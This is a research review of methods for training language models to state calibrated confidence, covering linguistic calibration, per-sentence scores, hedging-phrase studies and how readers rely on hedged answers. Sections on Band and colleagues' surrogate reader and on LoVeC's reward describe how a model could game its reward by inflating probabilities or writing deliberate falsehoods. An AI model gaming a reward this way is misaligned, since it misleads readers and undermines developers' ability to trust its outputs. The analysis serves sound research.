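Reinforcement learning can't reward expressions of doubt that a model never produces, so Band and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. A larger model turned each question into a request such as "Write a paragraph about [the question's subject]."

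For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 then summarized the eight in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim recurred. A claim that appeared in six of the eight might get "I estimate a 75% chance", and one that appeared in all eight "I am certain". Llama was then fine-tuned on the requests and their summaries, a step called summary distillation. This step takes the idea of using an answer's frequency as its confidence target and extends it to whole paragraphs. A false claim that the model makes every time therefore still gets full confidence.

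Reinforcement learning can correct this because it uses the true answers. The model writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer to the original trivia question, and the reward depends on the forecast. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs. Those roughly 768,000 readings were too many for people and would have been expensive even with Claude, so Band and colleagues trained a cheaper surrogate reader on 20,000 paragraphs that Claude had already read.

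The surrogate reader consists of two models. One, with 3 billion parameters, lists every answer the paragraph suggests to the question. The other, based on Llama 2 7B, estimates how probable each listed answer is according to the paragraph. This split avoids having to spread probability over every possible string of text.

Because the second model rates each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 1, and a writer could take advantage of that. Suppose two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Reporting those chances honestly earns −0.67 on average. A paragraph that persuaded the surrogate reader to give both answers 100% would earn 0, the highest possible logarithmic score. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

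reward = log f(x, z)_y − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

They set λ to 5, so the paragraph that claims 100% for both answers now earns −5. They prove that any λ above 1 makes honest probabilities the best report again. Multiplying every probability by a number Z greater than 1 adds log Z to the reward but brings a penalty of λ(Z − 1), which is larger because log Z is always less than Z − 1.

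The penalty also discourages paragraphs that suggest no answer. The probabilities for such a paragraph add up to 0, so it loses 5 points on top of the −9.2 for missing the true answer. A second penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it produced after summary distillation, which makes it harder for the model to exploit the surrogate reader's mistakes.

### A racing designer's biography

Band and colleagues illustrate the result with two biographies of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, generated by two models that had not been trained on biographies. The model trained only for accuracy generated a biography that describes him as British, born in 1949, and a member of the Williams team from 1981, in a confident tone throughout. Byrne is in fact South African and made his name at Benetton and Ferrari.

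The model trained for linguistic calibration gives 75% confidence that Byrne was a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". It gives a 50% likelihood that he designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. A reader would know that the details need checking, which is an improvement. But the model also gives 90% confidence that he has won design awards including the Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism.

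The example also shows how hard it is to score such text claim by claim. The 50% confidence applies to a list of three teams, one of which is correct. Several of the safest statements contain little information, such as the closing claims that Byrne had a profound impact on Formula 1 and that his designs helped teams succeed.

### Results for Llama 2 7B

Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama 2 7B that they trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without expressing confidence. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). In the first five rows, the reader forecasts the answer to one question per paragraph. The reader is Claude 2, except in the second row. In the last row, the scores cover every factual claim in the text.

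| Test | Trained for accuracy | Summary distillation | Summary distillation, then forecast reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% / 0.37 | 61% / 0.17 | 65% / 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60% / 0.40 | 57% / 0.16 | 60% / 0.12 |
| Jeopardy | 64% / 0.36 | 62% / 0.16 | 66% / 0.09 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 56% / 0.44 | 55% / 0.31 | 57% / 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38% / 0.62 | 39% / 0.39 | 39% / 0.34 |
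| Biographies, by claim | 40% / 0.60 | 44% / 0.30 | 47% / 0.27 |

The first column makes the improvement look larger than it is. Band and colleagues scored text without confidence statements as if every claim were made with 100% confidence, so its ECE is its error rate. This matches how people read such text, but it means almost any expression of doubt would have improved the score. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The forecast reward lowered ECE on every test, by a third on TriviaQA and about an eighth on BioASQ, and accuracy rose slightly.

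On TriviaQA, the trained model was about as well calibrated as the summaries, which had an ECE of 0.11. On SciQ it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21 against 0.30 for the summaries. The trained model needs only a single response, whereas the summaries require eight paragraphs from Llama and one from Claude for every request.

Band and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results provide less evidence about discrimination. In their reliability diagrams, though, the model's confidence covered a wide range and followed accuracy fairly closely on TriviaQA, so the model wasn't just repeating its average accuracy.

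Calibration only partly carried over to science questions. On BioASQ, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than on TriviaQA, and the ECE was 0.34, which is what a model would get if it were right 39% of the time but claimed 73% confidence on average. This is still much better than always claiming 100%, but a reader who relied on the stated confidence would be wrong far more often than expected.

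The biographies are the only direct test of confidence throughout a text. During training, each paragraph's reward depended on a single trivia question, so most of its sentences had no direct effect on the reward. For the test, the models wrote about 500 people with Wikipedia entries. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, discarded subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It read percentages directly and converted phrases to probabilities using a published table. The trained model's ECE was 0.27, less than half that of the model trained for accuracy. GPT-4's ECE was 0.28 in its usual style and 0.21 when the prompt asked it to state its uncertainty. GPT-4 was also right far more often than the trained model, though, with 76% of its claims correct when asked to state its uncertainty.

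On biographies, the model trained with summary distillation alone was more accurate than the one trained specifically for accuracy, which surprised Band and colleagues. They attribute this to its tendency to make less precise claims that are still objective and correct. "He worked in motor racing" counts as much as "he joined Williams in 1981" and is much more likely to be true, so the higher accuracy does not show that the model knew more or told the reader more. Vague claims could also lower ECE, because a model that states high confidence in claims that are hard to get wrong will look well calibrated.

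### What the human readers did

The ECE on TriviaQA was similar for Claude (0.11) and human readers (0.12), which suggests that training did not merely tailor the model to its surrogate reader. The human readers were crowdworkers who read one paragraph from each of the three models for each of 1,008 questions, though their task differed somewhat from ordinary reading.

Both Claude and the crowdworkers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text and suits cases where the user depends entirely on the model. But most readers know something about the subject and would combine it with what they read, so a text that is calibrated for a reader with no background knowledge may not be calibrated for them. For example, someone who knew that Byrne was South African would probably trust the rest of his biography less.

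The crowdworkers also saw the true answer, so they were interpreting each paragraph rather than forecasting an unknown outcome. They reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its leading answer and whether that answer was right.

The human readers were also not typical. Band and colleagues gave a first test to 117 people and a second, hour-long test to the 32 who passed, then hired the best 15. Both tests used unambiguous paragraphs. They later dropped five of the 15 because their judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's, so some of the agreement between people and Claude comes from the selection. Even so, the confidence levels that people and Claude reported for the final model's paragraphs had a correlation of only 0.63. People and Claude often read individual paragraphs differently, although their readings gave similar ECEs.

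The experiment therefore gives good evidence that careful people can extract calibrated probabilities from these paragraphs, though the task is easier because many of the probabilities are written as percentages. It gives much less evidence about hedging phrases, as Band and colleagues acknowledge when they call for research on how people interpret ambiguous ones.

### A score after every sentence

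In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, rather than express confidence in the prose. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, on descriptions of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about.

A fact-checking model compares each sentence with web search results and gives it a factuality score from 0 to 10. Let fᵢ be that score and cᵢ the stated confidence, both divided by 10. The core of the reward is the average over all the sentences of:

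fᵢ × log(cᵢ) + (1 − fᵢ) × log(1 − cᵢ)

For sentences that are entirely true or entirely false, this is the logarithmic score. Intermediate factuality scores create the same ambiguity that Huang and colleagues found in whole answers. A confidence of 7 may mean either that a sentence has a 70% chance of being true or that 70% of what it says is true.

Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which takes less compute and trains a model to favour one of two given outputs. Both outputs contain the same text, but the favoured one has the fact-checker's scores as its confidence levels, and the other has random wrong ones.

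For a fair comparison, each method scored the same fixed text, sentence by sentence. The table gives Llama's results on 183 biographies, a kind of text not specifically selected for training. Rank correlation measures how well confidence orders the sentences by factuality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. LUQ, an earlier method, samples several complete answers and checks how far they support each sentence. The calibration error is a version of ECE that allows for partly correct sentences.

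| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, preference optimization | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

LoVeC's scores improve on LUQ's almost entirely in calibration. The two methods rank sentences about equally well, here and on the other two test sets. Huang and colleagues note that LUQ was designed to produce scores that track correctness rather than calibrated probabilities, so its calibration error is a fairly easy benchmark to beat. LoVeC also produced and scored 792 answers about 20 times faster than LUQ because it writes each answer only once. Averaging the two methods' scores raised rank correlation by about another five points, so repeated sampling picks up some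 information that the trained scores miss.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than either alternative, even with the same amount of training. Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason in a case study of only two sentences, which looked at the probabilities the models gave to each score. After a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the model trained by reinforcement learning ranked the scores in order, from 10 down to 0. The fine-tuned model also put 10 first, but followed it with 0, 1 and 4. ConfTuner's loss was designed to correct this failure to follow numerical order.

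The model also appears to use its earlier scores. When Zhang and colleagues hid them, rank correlation on the original subjects fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that the model anchors each score to the previous one. Another possibility is that the model had trained only on text with the scores visible, so hiding them gave it unfamiliar input.

### Choosing what to claim

The confidence term in the LoVeC reward gives a false sentence the maximum reward if its confidence score is 0, because that score is perfectly calibrated. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this weakness. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not penalize false claims as such, and Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as secondary in methods of this kind.

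The published reward code includes a bonus for factual sentences, but it is too small to remove the incentive to write obvious falsehoods. A true sentence with a confidence score of 10 earns 33.1 points, and a false one with a score of 0 earns 31.6. A sentence with a 90% chance of being true and a score of 9 earns 30.9 on average, so in principle the model would earn more by replacing it with an obvious falsehood scored 0.

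Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this happened. The length and factuality of the answers stayed about the same after training, and a check of 100 answers per method found no repetitive or formulaic text. The model may never have written enough deliberate falsehoods for training to reinforce them. Preference optimization avoids the incentive because both outputs have the same text and differ only in their scores.

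A reward like RLCR's, applied to each sentence, would score true sentences higher than false ones, but it wouldn't stop the model from being vague. A trivia question determines what the model has to answer, whereas in a biography the model chooses which claims to make. If the reward is an average over sentences, the best strategy is to write only what is certain to be true. Zhang and colleagues measured the length, variety and vocabulary of the answers, which might not reveal a shift towards safer claims. Band and colleagues' reward discourages vagueness better, because the question comes from outside the text and a vague paragraph doesn't help the reader answer it. But they ask only one question per paragraph, which tests only part of the text. Asking several would test more of it but require more readings.

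### Confidence in the prose or beside it

*LoGU* (2024) presents a simpler alternative, in which the model expresses doubt about specific details in its answer. It addresses two faults: failing to express uncertainty and expressing it about the wrong things. Training uses supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, on data made by breaking long answers into individual claims. The paper reports more accurate answers and better-placed expressions of doubt, without a loss of comprehensiveness. But the method treats each claim as either doubtful or not, so a reader can see what to check but cannot tell a claim with a 60% chance of being true from one with a 10% chance.

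| | Band and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *LoGU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of confidence | Percentages and phrases in the text | Score from 0 to 10 after each sentence | Doubt expressed in the text, or not |
| Basis of training | Claim frequency, then a reader's forecasts | Fact-checks of each sentence | Examples and preferences built from separate claims |
| Main extra cost of training | Eight paragraphs per request, summaries and a surrogate reader | Fact-checking every sentence | Breaking answers into claims |

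Once trained, all three kinds of model express their confidence as they write, without sampling more answers. But preparing them takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours for their whole project, and Band and colleagues needed Claude to write thousands of summaries and forecasts before starting reinforcement learning.

Scores beside the text are more convenient for software. A program can hide them, highlight every sentence below 5 or send those sentences to a fact-checker without changing the wording. The prose also stays free of the constant "I estimate" and "I believe" that make Byrne's biography tiring to read. But each score covers a whole sentence, so a well-known career and a doubtful date of birth in the same sentence get the same score. A low score also doesn't show what the truth might be, whereas Band and colleagues' model can offer alternatives.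 When asked about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, it gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%.

No direct comparison shows which approach is better calibrated. Zhang and colleagues left out both Band and colleagues' method and LoGU because they considered confidence expressed in natural language unsuited to automated numerical comparison. Band and colleagues had already converted the confidence phrases in their biographies into probabilities, but the result depends on the probability assigned to each phrase.

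## What probability does a hedging phrase convey, and can models learn to match it?

In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed a scale to standardize what the agency's officers meant by hedging phrases. According to the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, "probable" meant about 75% on Kent's scale, with a permitted range of 63% to 87%, and "almost certain" meant about 93%. Researchers later tested how 23 NATO officers read such phrases in sentences like "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", and found that the officers didn't use Kent's scale, although they knew it.

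*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and calculated the average probability people assigned to each of 35 expressions. The averages ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. A few high answers could account for the 7%, because nobody can answer below 0% to balance them. For 29 of the 35 expressions, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain.

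A much larger set of readings comes from an online quiz in which Kucharski (2026, *CAPphrase*) asked more than 5,000 people to give a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026, *Tidy Tuesday*) calculated the averages and spread. The last column of the table gives pooled averages from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies of laypeople.

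| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers | Mean in health studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94% | 6 points | 90–99% | – |
| Likely | 73% | 10 points | 60–85% | 72% |
| Probable | 71% | 12 points | 60–85% | 70% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 21 points | 25–80% | – |
| Might happen | 40% | 18 points | 15–60% | – |
| Unlikely | 19% | 11 points | 5–30% | 18% |

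The two sets of averages are very close, although one comes from quiz players and the other mostly from patients, students and members of the public. Individual interpretations vary far more. In the health studies, people took "probable" to mean anything from 20% to 100% and "unlikely" to mean anything from 0% to 85%, though the most extreme answers may be mistakes.

People agree most on "about even", which most of the quiz players put at exactly 50%, and they agree fairly well on phrases near certainty. They agree least on phrases that express only possibility, probably because "might happen" is literally true whether an event has a 15% or a 60% chance.

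The psychologists Dhami and Wallsten, cited by Vogel and colleagues, argued that each person nevertheless has a stable vocabulary of probability phrases, which can differ considerably from other people's. People agree more on the order of the phrases than on the numbers. In another study cited by Vogel and colleagues, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different percentages. A model that chooses its phrases well could therefore show most readers which of its answers are more reliable, even if they disagree about how reliable. Differences between readers thus affect discrimination less than calibration.

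A developer can't work out what probability "unlikely" conveys by subtracting the figure for "likely" from 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), a survey of 188 people, "quite likely" averaged 79%, but "quite unlikely" averaged 11% instead of 21%.

### Stakes, manners and nationality

The same word conveys a slightly lower probability when the event is more serious. Andreadis and colleagues found that people put a "common" health event at 50% when it was mild and 43% when it was severe. For "rare" events the figures were 14% and 10%.

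Speakers also choose phrases for reasons other than probability. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. Teigen (2022) concludes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that such phrases carry information about the situation as well as the strength of an expectation. A patient who hears "it's possible" from a doctor may wonder whether the doctor is unsure or being kind. It is unclear how readers interpret the same words from a chatbot.

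Differences between English-speaking countries seem small. Kucharski estimates in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that Americans gave percentages about 1.03 times those British people gave for the same phrase. But only 40 of the 5,174 people in the dataset said they were not fluent in English, so the quiz cannot show how well a table of English phrases would serve readers who are not fluent.

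### What the spread does to calibration

Suppose a model uses "likely" only when its answer has a 73% chance of being right, which matches the average reading in the quiz. The model is underconfident by 13 points for a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60%, and overconfident by 12 points for one who takes it to mean 85%. Because the word has no single numerical meaning, training cannot calibrate it for both readers at once.

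The Brier score gives a sense of how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, m the average probability that readers take from the phrase and s the standard deviation of their readings. The expected score, averaged over readers, is:

(m − p)² + s² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the model's error in choosing the phrase. The second is the penalty from disagreement between readers, which equals the penalty for misstating the probability to everyone by one standard deviation. Saying "likely" therefore adds about as much penalty as a 10-point error, and "realistic possibility" about as much as a 21-point error. Before training, the models in earlier sections often overstated their accuracy by 30 points or more. For a well-chosen phrase, disagreement between readers is therefore a smaller problem than the model's overconfidence.

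The difficulty is choosing words that readers will understand as intended. Models can learn to use words consistently, since GPT-3 learned to use even arbitrary names as confidence labels.

### A table, an average or a distribution

A developer can adopt a fixed table, like Kent's, and train the model to follow it. This makes the model's usage consistent, but it only helps readers who know and use the table. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal Probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines. In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" officially means 40–50%, well below the quiz average of 57%.

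A table that assigns probabilities to words can differ greatly from how people understand those words, as drug labels show. The European Commission defines a "common" side effect as one that affects 1–10% of patients, but Andreadis and colleagues found that laypeople took the word to mean 59% on average. "Rare" officially means 0.01–0.1%, but laypeople took it to mean 10%.

Another option is to ask readers what probability a phrase conveys and use the average. This removes the gap between official and everyday meanings, but it hides how much readers disagree. "Better than even" and "realistic possibility" average 58% and 57% in Kucharski's data, so a model working from averages could use either. But the standard deviation is 7 points for "better than even" and 21 for "realistic possibility", so the first is a much better choice.

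A distribution for each phrase keeps this information. Peiqi Wang and colleagues took this approach in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024). They learned distributions for 16 hedging terms and used them to correct calibration after the text had been written, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025). *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method replaces one hedging word with another. For example, if claims marked "likely" were right only half the time, it could substitute a weaker word. The paper's main criticism is that the method treats each word separately, whereas readers interpret the hedges in a sentence such as "I think it might be Lagos, but I'm not certain" together.

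### Training on hedged sentences

Tao and colleagues collected ratings of whole sentences. They had four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from no hedging to refusing to answer. Five crowdworkers then rated each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100.

Many of the ratings looked careless. Some workers gave 100 to a refusal, although the instructions asked for 0. Tao and colleagues therefore identified the workers who had consistently rated refusals correctly and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each level. They then discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the mean. Only 12,762 ratings remained, and 1,622 sentences had at least the three ratings needed for the final test set.

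This screening probably removed a lot of noise, but it also removed genuine disagreement. Even if every worker had been careful, a cut-off of one standard deviation would typically discard about a third of the ratings. Each sentence's confidence level also came from the language model that wrote it, so if the model intended moderate confidence and most people read the sentence as much weaker, the screening would have dropped their ratings. The remaining ratings are useful as typical readings but are a poor guide to how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple" and suggest modelling the distribution of readings in future.

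They used the data to train a small network that converts a sentence into a confidence score. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when prompted to do the same job. The comparison favours the small network because it was trained on ratings screened in the same way as the test ratings.

Tao and colleagues used this converter to score the wording of ordinary answers. Most models hedged poorly unless told to hedge. On SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. Whether hedged wording or percentages worked better varied by model. When Claude stated a percentage instead, its ECE was 0.49 and its AUROC was 0.49, both worse than with hedged wording. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.53 with hedged wording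 and 0.72 with percentages.

Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. They had it answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times, measured how far the answers agreed in meaning using a version of Kuhn and colleagues' method, and converted the result to one of the five levels. For each question, they trained Qwen on 40 sentences that the larger models had written at that level, for 8,000 examples in all. The table shows the results on other SimpleQA questions and on NQ-Open, an easier set. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, another fine-tuning method, also aims to match hedges to the model's own uncertainty.

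| Source of Qwen3-8B's confidence | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, before training | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| Wording, when told to hedge | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.57 |
| Wording, after training | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.28 / 0.73 |
| Stated percentage | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.49 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.73 |

On NQ-Open, the trained model's wording in a single response separated right answers from wrong ones as well as repeated sampling did. On SimpleQA, where the training questions came from, the improvement was small, and telling the untrained model to hedge worked better. An ECE of 0.76 means that Qwen's wording still conveyed high confidence while most of its answers were wrong.

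The training examples may be partly to blame. Tao and colleagues' published prompt gives the larger models the correct answer and asks them to word it in 50 ways. Qwen was therefore trained to state correct answers, including ones it would never have given, with hedges based on how much its own answers agreed with each other. If Qwen had given the same wrong answer ten times, its training examples would have stated the right answer with high confidence. Pairing each hedge with the answer Qwen gave would avoid this mismatch.

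### Rewriting an answer with stronger or weaker phrases

Yeh and colleagues leave the answering model unchanged and have a second model rewrite its answer. Their method, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, uses a list that pairs each hedging phrase with a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1. The curve's mean represents the probability the phrase typically conveys, and its concentration represents how closely readings of the phrase agree.

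The method first estimates how confident the original answer should sound. This estimate can come from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers. It then corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, much as Hager and colleagues corrected answer frequencies. Writing μ for the original mean and μ′ for the corrected one, the formula is:

log(μ′ / (1 − μ′)) = w × log(μ / (1 − μ)) + b

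The method learns only w and b, so it needs little data. Yeh and colleagues fit them on the first 30% of each question set and tested on the rest. The method leaves the concentration unchanged, because how much readers should agree can't be inferred from whether answers are right or wrong.

Next, the software finds the 30 phrases whose means are closest to the corrected mean and keeps the five whose whole distributions fit best. The second model receives these five phrases with the original answer and rewrites the answer to match them.

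Yeh and colleagues tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B. When rewriting started from the agreement among sampled answers, it reduced a version of ECE designed for distributions by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a given passage) and 45% on TruthfulQA. When it started from the original wording, it reduced the error by 38%, 43% and 40%. The rewritten answers followed the target distribution less closely when the second model received only that distribution, without the list of phrases.

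Three small language models interpreted the rewritten answers, so these figures don't show how people would interpret them. The same models had also supplied the distributions for the list, by rating about 20 sentences for each phrase, such as versions of "The neighbour is home", three times each. The spread of a distribution therefore reflects differences between sentences, between models and between repeated runs of the same model, but not between people.

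Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against Tao and colleagues' human ratings and found a fairly high rank correlation of 0.85, but they had included examples of human readings from the same dataset in the models' prompt. Because Tao and colleagues had already screened out most of the disagreement, the check can support only the averages, not the spread. Asking people to rate even a few hundred of the rewritten answers would be a much better test.

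The human data are also biased by who took part. About 77% of Kucharski's respondents said English was their first language, two-thirds lived in Britain or the United States, and Thimons describes the group as highly educated. In about half of the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled, most participants were students, and only one study included patients. A developer building a medical chatbot would benefit from collecting new ratings from the people who will use it.

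Yeh and colleagues also introduce Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. When readers take a phrase to mean 75% on average and the answer is wrong, this penalty grows as they agree more closely on what the phrase means, whereas the penalty in the Brier calculation above shrinks. A model trained to minimize Faithfulness Divergence might therefore learn to use vague phrases for doubtful answers. Yeh and colleagues say their measure is for diagnosis and should not be a training target.

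### Numbers or phrases?

Tao and colleagues argue for phrases because people naturally express doubt this way and rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage. Many readers also find probabilities hard to use. But Andreadis and colleagues found 12 groups whose members had chosen between formats for health risks, and in 10 of them most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which doctors preferred to describe probabilities in words while their patients preferred to receive numbers.

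Numbers are also more precise than phrases. "Likely" and "probable" convey almost the same probability, so a long list of phrases conveys fewer distinct levels of confidence than it has phrases. But many models use only a few percentages, and replacing those with five or six phrases that convey clearly different probabilities would lose little information. It would lose much more for a model trained to spread its confidence over the whole scale.

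A model could give both a phrase and a number, as in "probably Lagos (about 70%)". Readers who can use the number learn from it what the phrase means, and other readers get a rough idea from the phrase. In the six groups that could choose a combination, 18% to 54% of people preferred it. The combination only works if the model can choose a phrase that suits the number.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models put probabilities into words. They simulated 100 forecasts, each a set of 100 probability estimates, and presented them as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

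The main score measures whether a model's phrases follow the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood. Its choices differed from published expert definitions by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for seven other models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78 on the main score and DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.18. The seriousness of the event made no consistent difference. Giving the models the main figures, instead of having them work these out from the estimates, didn't help either, which suggests that the weaker models have trouble choosing the words.

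This is a practical problem for the training methods in earlier sections, because researchers tested most of them on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A small model might learn to state accurate percentages and still translate them badly into words. Yeh and colleagues' list of phrases is one way to avoid this, since the software chooses the candidates.

No model scored above 0.40 for describing how certain a forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, although this rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance of the estimates. They conclude that even the best models lack a reliable vocabulary for this kind of uncertainty. But the test may exaggerate the weakness. Under one of the two penalties, a model that used only two of the seven phrases would score at most 0.36, even if it always put them in the right order. Also, even in the least certain forecasts,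 the estimates had a standard deviation of at most 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might have called every forecast "highly certain".

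## Do readers make better decisions with such answers?

Stated confidence is useful only if readers notice it, rely more on confident answers than on doubtful ones, and make better decisions as a result. A reader may notice the stated doubt and use the answer anyway, or distrust the answer but have no better one.

### How people read doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers. The researchers chose questions with a wide range of token probabilities, so the models got only 50–63% of them right.

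When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The AUROC of people's estimates was about 0.6 for each model, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' token probabilities. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, people's estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence. So readers notice hedges, at least when a reply opens with one.

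Readers' estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. A model that hedges and then writes a fluent paragraph supporting its answer may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

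Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the token probabilities. People's estimates were then better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and the estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers thinks developers can train models to write such explanations, but the experiment involved only prompting and selecting ratings.

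### Choosing when to rely on an answer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people act on hedges. They asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". The participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers, but relied on nearly 90% of both the confident answers and the plain ones, which began with words such as "The answer is…". So a model that hedges only some of its doubtful answers will make the rest sound certain.

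Zhou and colleagues ran three versions of a longer game, with 25 new people in each. Over 50 rounds, players saw full answers from an AI, half of which were wrong, and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking up the answer themselves.

In the first version, every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second, the AI stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and people made the right choice in 76% of those rounds. They would have done about as well by always following the wording, which was misleading in five of the 20 rounds. More worryingly, people made the right choice only 86% of the time in the last 30 rounds, even though the wording was perfectly reliable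 again.

In the third version, the AI hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. People did worse in those rounds, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%. So confident mistakes had a more lasting effect than unnecessary hedges.

Most readers would probably score lower than these participants did. Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude spammers, and apart from the planted errors, the wording in their experiment separated right from wrong answers perfectly. The trained models in earlier sections mostly had an AUROC below 0.9, so their readers would see misleading wording throughout, not just in the first 20 rounds.

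People also respond differently to the same wording in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the task with the opening words in English and one other language (French, German or Japanese). They recruited 45 bilingual people for each language pair to compare each person's choices in the two languages. They then multiplied how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o's confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong.

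| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is a rough estimate. It assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it combines reliance on geography answers with errors on exam questions.

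GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues suggest that listeners take phrases like "I think" less seriously as signs of doubt in Japanese because speakers use them so routinely. A developer who trains a model to hedge in English can't assume that translated hedges will have the same effect.

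### Do decisions improve?

Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to choose their own answers to the exam questions after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51% compared with 52% for GPT-3.5). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

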